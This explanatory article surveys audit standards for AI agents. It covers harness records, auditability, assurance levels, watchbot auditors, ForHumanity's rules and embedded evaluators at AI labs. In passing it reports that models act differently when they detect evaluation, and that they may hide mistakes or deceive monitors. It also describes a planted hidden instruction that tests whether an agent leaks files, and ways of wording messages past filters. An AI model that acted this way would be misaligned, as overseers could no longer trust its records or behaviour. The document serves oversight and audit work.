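# Open audit standards for AI agents

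## What auditing an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as email, databases or computer code. Companies use agents to answer customers, change files and spend money, often with little human review of each step. Auditing an agent means comparing evidence of what it did with stated criteria, which may come from a company's own policy, a contract, a law or a technical standard. An open audit standard would be a published, freely usable specification of what agents must record and how auditors must check it. Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing and product certification, and writers on AI do not yet use it consistently.

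### From a request to a record

An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that does everything else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the spread of the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which requires four elements to be at work while the task runs: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a means of deciding what the model sees; and controls such as limits and checks. An "evaluation harness" is different software that runs after the task has ended.

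Take an agent that reads customer files and emails a summary to a manager. Its operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it, has supplied one tool for reading files and another for sending mail. (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "operator" differently, for a user who closely directs the agent's work.) Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, describes the sequence. The harness sends the model the manager's request and a description of the two tools. The model replies with structured text containing the name of the file reader and its argument, a customer number. Nothing has happened outside the model until the harness extracts the argument and queries the database. The harness returns the file's contents in its next message, and the model replies with the name of the mail tool, an address and the text of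 the summary. The harness passes these to the mail server and reports the result to the model. The cycle continues until the model replies without a tool call.

The harness can write a line to a file at each pass. Those lines make up the record, the stored account of what the agent did, under whose authority and with what result. If the model's last message reads "I have sent the summary", that message is only model output. Evidence that the email was sent has to come from the harness's entry for the call or from the mail server's log. The operator usually runs the harness, so it usually writes the record of its own agent's conduct. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the operator's software receives only a report of what ran, so each company holds part of the evidence.

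Nothing guarantees that the record will be good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among a harness's duties, but the four-element test does not include a log. Separate tools exist to fill this gap. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small program of the same name that sits inside an agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. Without such a tool, a customer who asks what the agent did with their data gets little more than the operator's own description.

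### Why a test before release cannot answer for a deployed agent

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a similar agent the day after it sends an email, when the recipient complains that the message disclosed something it should not have. They argue that in most deployed systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible, because logs tend to omit failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Their evidence comes from open-source projects and not commercial deployments, so their claim about most deployed systems is a judgment rather than a count.

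Suppose the operator had tested the agent on 1,000 invented customer files before release and found no leak. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.997^1,000 is roughly 0.05. An agent that sends 10,000 summaries a month could then leak information in about thirty of them. More testing would narrow the estimated failure rate, but it would not show whether the email in the complaint leaked information.

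Conditions in real use also differ from those in the test. Nian and colleagues point to changing external services, updates to the add-on skills an agent can call, human approvals, and combinations of several agents, all of which are part of the deployment rather than the model. Some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) reports from the same review that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use.

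The one use of inspection before release for an auditor is to check whether there will be anything to audit. In the email case, a scan of the code could reveal that the mail tool writes no structured log, or that the customer-record query has no step at which a person could approve it. An operator can fix either problem before release. Log entries that were never written can't be recovered afterwards, so an investigator has to work from whatever traces survive elsewhere.

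Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the agent complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that determination. They divide it into five dimensions, from the recovery of actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. An agent can therefore be auditable even if nobody ever audits it, and an auditor can spend weeks on an agent that is not auditable without reaching a verdict.

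They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability. It is less obvious in law, where strict liability could make the operator pay for the leaked email even if no one established how it leaked. Some of the disagreement over agents is about whether that would be enough.

### Audits, evaluations, monitoring and certificates

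In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four activities that often go by one name. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it; the trial on 1,000 invented files was an evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, for example that the agent sends mail only to addresses inside the company. Continuous monitoring looks for changes that might invalidate an earlier conclusion, and they want it because a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Engineers who watch an agent's tool calls on a dashboard are monitoring it, but they have not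 audited it until someone judges those calls against a criterion.

Who conducts an audit matters as much as the method. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a management function that reports directly to the board. A company may outsource that function entirely, so an audit conducted by outside staff is not necessarily external. An external audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party independent of both the operator and the developer. Independence from the developer matters for agents because the company that built the model and the company that deployed the agent may each have reason to blame the other for a leak. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations conduct them differently and partly because the results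 are rarely shared outside the organisation. Their list of external auditors includes audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and the "notified bodies" that EU member states designate to assess high-risk AI systems.

Brundage and colleagues focus on audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. They set aside firms that only deploy such models, which would include the operator of the email agent, and add that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems right for a general claim that the agent is safe, but too strong for a claim about one event, because an auditor can check what went out in the mail server's log whether or not anyone has examined the model.

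In certification, a body issues a certificate attesting that an organisation conforms to a standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) classes the certification of AI management systems as third-party conformity assessment. "Assurance" is the least settled term of the group. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, a newspaper column addressed to company directors, uses it to mean the formal opinion that an audit produces. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes audits, which examine a system's outcomes, from assurance, which also examines the processes behind them. Brundage and colleagues would call both kinds of examination auditing.

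Published work on AI audits seldom meets the stricter definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, set three conditions for a legitimate audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and a system-level evaluation of risks. Most of the audits it covered had no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. But over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe a young research literature better than the audits paying clients receive.

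### Standards for agents and standards for auditors

A system standard sets out what the agent and its operator must do. For the email agent, it might require a log entry for every outgoing message, with the recipient, the full text and the person on whose authority the agent acted. It might also forbid sending customer data outside the company without approval. An audit standard sets out how the audit must be done and who may do it. It might require the auditor to compare the agent's log with the mail server's, specify how many messages to sample and how to choose them, and bar auditors who have a financial stake in the result.

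Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) show the division, though at the level of the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, which are a company's arrangements for governing its use of AI. According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements meant to ensure that the bodies that audit and certify companies against 42001 are competent and rigorous. The resulting certificate covers how a company manages its AI. It does not establish whether a particular agent mishandled a customer's file, which can happen even at a company with exemplary procedures.

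A standard for operators can exist without a standard for auditors, and vice versa. If operators all keep the same log but auditors follow no common method, two auditors may read one log and disagree, and a customer can't tell which was careless. Auditors can also share a method when operators follow no common standard, because they can check each company against its own policies. Brundage and colleagues accept such audits but note that confirming a company kept its promises is worth little if it promised almost nothing. An open audit standard for agents would have to cover both operators and auditors.

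### What "open" can mean

The word "open" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the standard, the auditor's tools, the records or the findings.

A standard is open in the weakest sense if anyone can obtain the text. ISO/IEC 42006 is open in this sense, but a copy costs 159 Swiss francs, which even a volunteer building an auditing tool on it would have to pay. An auditing tool is open if its software is open source, so that outsiders can inspect it and run it themselves. Halo-record is open source, and anyone who has one of its logs can check the fingerprints in it without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. However, publishing the program does not oblige an operator to share the logs.

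An audit's findings can be public even when only the auditors can see the records behind them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, in some cases on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

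Michael Trestman's *Open Watchbot Transparency* proposes auditors that are themselves AI agents, called watchbots. They would be open source, independent of the company they inspect, and free for anyone to deploy, including journalists and consumer groups. Some would search public data, while others would be embedded inside an organisation with permission to see its private data. The embedded kind would write a detailed private report for the operator and only a redacted summary for the public. On records and findings, this comes close to what Brundage and colleagues propose. The two proposals differ mainly in who may build and run the auditor, and in whether the public can inspect how it works. For the customer whose details went out in the email, access to the records probably matters most, since an operator could adopt a free standard and open-source tools without showing anyone the log.

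There are four positions on how to govern agents. Trestman argues for open standards and publicly built auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour confidential audits by experts because, they argue, many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Others would rely on standards boards, certification and legal duties, as the ISO standards and the EU's AI Act do. A fourth group starts from identity, permissions and liability. Nian and colleagues summarise one such proposal, by South and colleagues (2025), to issue signed tokens that state what a person has delegated to an agent. These tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards. The four groups disagree about what a record must contain, whether an outsider can trust a record that the operator's own harness wrote, what such a record can prove, and who could read the records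 of agents that act thousands of times a day.

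## The case for open standards and publicly built auditors

Michael Trestman's *Open Watchbot Transparency*, an unfinished draft, proposes a way for outsiders to audit a company's agents without waiting for a law. Operators whose agents do high-risk work would build systems that independent, open-source watchbots can inspect thoroughly and continuously. Companies would help pay for the shared infrastructure as a cost of doing business, and the findings would go to regulators and the public. Adoption would be voluntary. Trestman thinks any workable plan must be independent of government, because he expects that a scheme government has to build would arrive too late and might be unworkable. Regulators could still use watchbots in their own inspections.

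An embedded watchbot would read the language model's inputs and outputs. It would also examine the guardrails, which are filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs, and the application logic, the ordinary code that controls how the model is prompted and how its answers are used. It would then compare the actual results with those the operator expected. Watchbots working for other people could query it. Trestman imagines one for every consumer, which could check a company's contracts and the relevant parts of its AI before the consumer deals with the company, and others for employees or for particular regulations. The draft covers only the visibility that limits on agents would require, not the limits themselves, and Trestman concedes that it leaves more problems open than it settles.

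### Why outsiders would need the whole run

People cannot read everything that agents do. Trestman's draft attributes this to the speed of agents, the number of their decisions, reviewer fatigue and the cost of experts. If an agent sends 10,000 summaries a month and each takes two minutes to read, two full-time employees could read them all in a combined 333 hours or so. But if the agent drafts each summary a hundred times and sends one, reading all the drafts would take about 200 people. Reviewers can find anything the system does routinely by reading a small sample, but sampling works badly for rare events. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a leak that occurs once in 3,000 runs, a reviewer would have to read about 9,000 runs. The case for machine auditors therefore rests mostly on rare faults and on harm that someone must stop as it happens, and it assumes that an AI auditor recognises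 a fault when it reads it.

Explanations of single decisions have a different weakness. A customer may learn exactly why a bank charged a late fee and still have no workable way to contest it. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that her credit score was too low without disclosing the pattern in whom it rejects. In Trestman's main example, from health care, a model that tests have shown to be fair proposes treatment plans. The operator's code asks it for 100 plans for each patient, and a second model picks one that is cheap enough.

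Suppose that 5 per cent of the model's plans are cheap and inferior, and that this share is the same for rich and poor patients. A patient who receives the first plan generated has a 5 per cent chance of an inferior one. If the code generates 100 plans and picks the cheapest, the patient gets an inferior plan whenever at least one of the 100 is inferior, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. The operator could also generate one plan for patients with generous insurance and pick the cheapest of twenty for everyone else. Then 5 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second would receive inferior plans. The model is the same in all these cases, so it would pass a fairness test again. The medical explanation attached to the chosen plan might also be accurate. To detect the selection, the patient would need to see the rejected plans and the instruction the second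 model was given for rejecting them.

Only a record of the whole run can show this for one patient. Over thousands of patients, an outsider who knew the model's usual output could notice that far too many plans were cheap, even without access to the operator's code. But the excess could have several causes, and the operator could say that its patients had milder conditions. The record of the run would settle the question if the harness kept the discarded plans. Trestman presents the example as a gap in the EU's AI Act, which he reads as a law about models and training data. The Act's duties for high-risk uses apply to whole systems, so the gap is smaller than he suggests. His complaint that periodic audits show a system only at the time of inspection is harder to answer, since an operator can change a number in the code from 1 to 100 the next day.

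Trestman also worries about who builds the auditor, because he expects a company's pursuit of profit to shape both its application logic and anything it builds to check that logic. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, similarly complained that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves. The best evidence comes from other industries. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of their audit systems, describes a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firms they audited. It also cites research finding that car owners choose lenient inspectors when they can.

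These studies concern who selects and pays human auditors, so they support Trestman's demand for independence more directly than his demand for open source code. Open code would let a patient's lawyer read the watchbot's instructions and find out whether it ignores rejected plans.

### What an open framework would have to specify

Turned into a specification, the proposal needs answers under eight headings. The draft supplies some of them.

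| Requirement | What the draft specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Broad aims such as legal compliance, fairness and reliability | The actual tests, and who adopts them |
| Record format | Watchbots must see model inputs and outputs, guardrails, application logic and results | The fields, how long operators keep them, and protection against later edits |
| Access | Embedded watchbots may read private data | Who can withdraw permission, and what happens when no watchbot is available |
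| Auditor tools | Open source, for anyone to deploy | How anyone tests a watchbot's accuracy |
| Independence | The inspected company neither designs nor controls the watchbot | Whose model the watchbot uses, and on whose computers |
| Funding | Companies contribute, perhaps with governments | How much they pay, and who distributes it |
| Publication | A detailed private report and a redacted public summary | Who decides the redactions, and by what deadline |
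| Redress | Consumers' own watchbots help them argue their case | Who must answer a finding, and who pays for harm |

The missing criteria matter most, because a watchbot told to look for unfairness has nothing definite to test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an audit to use standardised, public criteria that an auditor can verify or observe. *Outsider Oversight* suggests taking criteria from existing law. An auditor can determine whether an advertising platform breaks the disparate treatment rules of the US Fair Housing Act, but may not be able to determine whether the platform is biased. For the treatment planner, a criterion might be that the operator keeps every plan the model generates and chooses among them on clinical grounds alone. Auditors can disagree even about a settled rule. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions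 disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, although a later trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.

A watchbot also depends on what the harness records, and current practice is not encouraging. Nian and colleagues cite a scan that produced 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, and they link each category of finding to the aspect of auditability it would most undermine. A published record format would let a watchbot report that a required field was missing, though it wouldn't repair those projects.

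*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype AI auditor that shows how much auditing depends on access. In one test scenario, an agent had lost a document it relied on, and the expected verdict was a confirmed finding. In another, nobody could verify from outside whether the agent's sources were up to date, so the expected verdict was "unknown", with a request that the owner run tests. The prototype's instructions and scenarios are public, but the whole auditor could not be published because the commercial platform that hosts it offers no complete export of the configuration. An open-source watchbot that calls a proprietary model could not be published in full either.

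Verma and colleagues want validated open-source toolkits and common infrastructure instead of tools that each auditor improvises. Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, is one of the nearest things to a publicly held AI auditor. Anthropic developed it, then handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that the industry would see its results as neutral. Petri can now run a model inside the software that would surround it in real use. But it creates its own test scenarios and does not read an operator's records, so it could not have found the discarded treatment plans.

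An auditor's independence depends on more than who owns it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A consumer group's watchbot that used the same model and surrounding software as the treatment planner would therefore score 0, however honest the group was, because both systems would tend to miss the same faults.

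Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations illustrate how much less an auditor could catch when it misses faults for the same reasons as the agent. Suppose that the agent and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults, and that 90 per cent of the auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. The auditor then catches only about 10 per cent of the faults that the agent missed. If an outside firm reports nine-tenths of what it catches, 8.9 per cent of those faults come to light. With a model from another vendor, for which they put the shared portion at 46 per cent, the auditor catches 50.9 per cent. All of these figures follow from assumptions, not from measurements of deployed agents.

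Adding more watchbots of the same kind would help little. If the misses of any two auditors have correlation ρ, a group of n auditors is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred watchbots are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Trestman's rule that anyone may deploy a watchbot adds protection only if people build them on different models.

The draft asks companies to pay for audits without saying how the money would reach the auditors, the detail that made the difference in the environmental trial. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press calls for leading AI companies to pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would start. Pooling the money would weaken the link between a company's payment and the report on that company. But if the Forum also chose the auditors, the companies would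 regain as a group the influence each had given up.

*Outsider Oversight* recommends a registry of all audit results so that operators cannot hide bad reports. At least summaries of the results would be open to the public or to people who pass a vetting procedure. Any such rule has to account for legitimate secrets. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as data on chemical or biological hazards.

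The draft is weakest on what should happen after a watchbot finds a problem. Trestman objects to explanations because people who understand a decision often cannot reverse it, but a patient with a watchbot's report would be in much the same position. A redress rule would have to make someone at the operator responsible for receiving complaints, preserving the run in question, answering by a deadline and correcting the harm. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a national system for reporting incidents, which could also help auditors decide where to look. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. Complaints are an uneven guide, though, because residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as poor street conditions.

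### ForHumanity's independent audit

Parts of this design are older than the current generation of agents. ForHumanity, a nonprofit organisation, drafts audit rules, called Independent Audit of AI Systems, through a public process. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, explained in *Communications of the ACM* that anyone who gave a contact address and signed a code of conduct could join the drafting. ForHumanity then had over 200 contributors and more than 3,400 lines of audit rules. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) reports over 3,200 contributors.

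Following the model of financial auditing, ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* calls for criteria that an organisation either meets or fails, and for independent certifying bodies to check them. Its rules on independence draw on the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was often checking arrangements on which it had advised. ForHumanity's licence bars a firm from auditing a client that it helps to comply. Auditors and companies may help draft the rules, but neither group controls them.

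ForHumanity has worked out several matters that Trestman's draft leaves open. It has written audit criteria for companies, and its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) explains how certification bodies should judge whether a company meets them. Its *CORE AAA System Governance* offers separate schemes for organisations that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. Carrier would also make auditors liable for certifying a company that did not qualify. But his auditors examine a company once a year, using proofs it supplies, so they could easily miss the treatment planner's selection rule.

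The rules are also less open than the process that produces them. ForHumanity claims every audit line as its intellectual property in its *Authored work acceptable use standards*, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions. A volunteer would probably need permission to publish instructions for a watchbot adapted from the rules. An audit standard that anyone may freely use would need a looser licence.

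### Would an operator opt in?

ForHumanity wants regular audits to be mandatory, whereas *Open Watchbot Transparency* relies on operators to volunteer. Trestman argues that inspection would let operators prove the quality of their agents and earn public trust, and that widespread good conduct might spare the industry heavier regulation. In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, lists confirming safety claims and adding outside expertise among the benefits of third-party assessment. The Forum endorses such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members considerable room to decide when to use them.

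A simple market shows how voluntary adoption could succeed. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for an agent service they knew to be honest and 60 for one they knew to be dishonest. If half the operators are honest and buyers cannot tell which, they pay 80. An honest operator can then pay 10 for an audit, charge 100 and end up 10 better off, so honest operators volunteer. Buyers infer that the others are dishonest and offer them 60, which is 20 less than before, even though no law requires an audit.

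The result depends on buyers who can understand the findings and are themselves harmed by bad conduct. In the treatment example, the organisation that buys the planner saves money on inferior plans while the patient bears the harm, so the organisation would pay nothing extra for a watchbot that exposed the practice. Voluntary adoption should therefore work better for an agent that handles a business customer's own files than for one that decides what a third party receives.

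Two audits of hiring software show what can happen when a company volunteers for an audit and sets its terms. According to *Outsider Oversight*, HireVue, which sells automated interviews, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of only one of its assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped frame its auditors' questions. An operator that joined a watchbot scheme could similarly limit scrutiny by opening its email agent to inspection but not its treatment planner. Trestman's draft does not settle who decides which systems are high-risk, or whether an operator may withdraw after a bad report.

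Trestman criticises the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House, because companies in competitive markets have little incentive to follow rules that do not bind them. He also expects companies to put profit before everything else. Both points apply to his own scheme, which relies on volunteers. Unlike the Blueprint, watchbots would produce specific findings that customers and journalists could use, but they could produce the most important ones only where an operator had given them access.

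Opting in could also be risky. Trestman asks whether a service would have to pause when no watchbot was available. If so, an attacker could stop the service by overloading its watchbots, a risk that operators outside the scheme would not face.

The draft contains no penalty for staying out. Public watchbots could still study an operator's prices, terms and visible behaviour, but outsiders have faced legal threats for such work. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. Even without such threats, a public watchbot would have no access to the discarded treatment plans.

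Carrier accepts a similar limit on ForHumanity's audits. He writes that bad actors will always defeat a transparent system, because published rules also show how to evade them, and that he designed his for organisations that want to comply. Brundage and colleagues treat the risk of gaming as a reason to protect audit criteria. But keeping the criteria secret would not get an operator that refuses all inspection to accept an audit. Pressure on that operator would have to come from the law, or from customers and insurers who decline to deal with uninspected agents.

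## The case for confidential audits by experts

Brundage and colleagues agree with Michael Trestman that nobody should have to take an AI company's word that its systems are safe. However, they do not think that public access to the evidence would solve the problem, because much of it is legitimately secret and hard for non-experts to interpret. They propose that outside experts examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

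### Why public information falls short

Companies may run some of their most capable models only internally, where the public can't test them. They also hold back details that would help an attacker, such as how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. When several models work together on a hard problem, for example, the final answer reveals less about how the system reached it.

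Suppose an AI agent emails summaries of customer files, and its operator uses a filter to block messages containing customer data. An auditor cannot judge the filter properly without knowing its rules, but anyone else who knew them could word a message to get past it. The operator can avoid this problem by showing the rules only to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The argument from expertise is stronger for some questions than for others. Anyone can see from a mail server's log that a summary went to the wrong address, but only people who know how training works can judge whether it has taught a model to hide its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers, so they mostly have the harder questions in mind.

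They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one component can give a false impression of the rest, a mistake they call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve the public version of an agent without learning of an internal version with wider permissions. The operator might relax a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of an agent that chains many tool calls. All of these could also happen at a company that only deploys agents.

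Private firms would do most of the auditing, since governments struggle to recruit specialists and to keep pace with the industry. Governments would set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and penalise negligent ones.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors have to take more on trust in some audits than in others. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers would know how much they can rely on an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

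| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape | Readiness and cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Queries to several versions of one system, its reasoning traces, some internal information | Tests found no evidence that the system can do a specified harmful thing | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Achievable; $300,000 to $600,000 |
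| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, sampled logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
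| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised hardware supplies | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

The dates for the upper three levels depend on investment that may not come, and the authors call their cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

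In their view, the best practice of January 2026 reached AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and they worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom saw. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, carried out one of the first audits to qualify as AAL-1. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and a draft internal review of it, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. All of this evidence came from Anthropic. Because an AAL-1 audit relies on the company for its evidence, it can expose weak reasoning or an obvious gap but not a determined deception.

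The levels describe confidence in a company, which is not quite what the customer complaining about one email needs. If the agent sends 120,000 summaries a year and an AAL-2 auditor samples 1,000 of them, the sample has a less than 1 per cent chance of including the disputed one. The auditor would have to request that specific run, and the operator would have to have kept it. Price is another obstacle, because even at the low estimate, an annual AAL-1 audit would add $2.50 to the cost of each summary. A large developer could afford this, but few small operators could.

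### What an auditor needs to see

The levels use terms for access that come from software testing and that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines for AI. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the context: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

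With black-box access to the email agent, an auditor could plant an invented customer file containing a hidden instruction to forward the file to a stranger, then watch a test mailbox to see whether the agent obeys. If nothing arrives, the auditor cannot tell whether the model ignored the instruction or a filter caught the message. This matters because a model that only the filter stopped could leak files once the operator changes the filter. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box tests tend to miss rare failures.

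Grey-box access could let an auditor see how close the agent came to making a mistake. If the model gave the wrong recipient a probability of 2 per cent, a single test would probably show no error, but the auditor would know to expect about 200 errors in 10,000 similar messages. White-box access would let the auditor use an algorithm to search for wording that makes the model leak, which would find failures that a person guessing at prompts would miss. However, an operator that rents its model doesn't have the weights, so the developer would have to cooperate. It could perhaps offer what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

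Like tests before release, these methods cannot establish what an agent did in a particular run. For that, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, which includes the harness's code, the agent's permissions and, most importantly, the record of the run. This is the most useful kind of access for investigating a complaint about a single event, and the easiest for an operator to provide.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any kind of model, and reduces some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also holds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That seems too confident for agents, whose behaviour depends on the state of the mailboxes, databases and other agents around them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an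 AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, explains that results vary more as testing moves from a model to a system and then to several agents. Black-box tests remain useful for checking that an operator has fixed a fault, since the auditor can send the planted file again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, deep access was mostly a proposal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord calling for outside assessment. By late November, they had put quite different arrangements in place.

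Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would fund this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

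The agreement with METR followed on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without disclosing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

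METR's position looks closest to AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. It cannot be AAL-3, which would give the auditor authority to examine anything, because model architecture is excluded. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic excludes it for fear of leaks, since the same evaluators may work for its competitors. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

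OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. The assignments are narrower than that list suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
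- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot share results about internal-only models with the public.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

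Thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, yet verifying a company's claims is half of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

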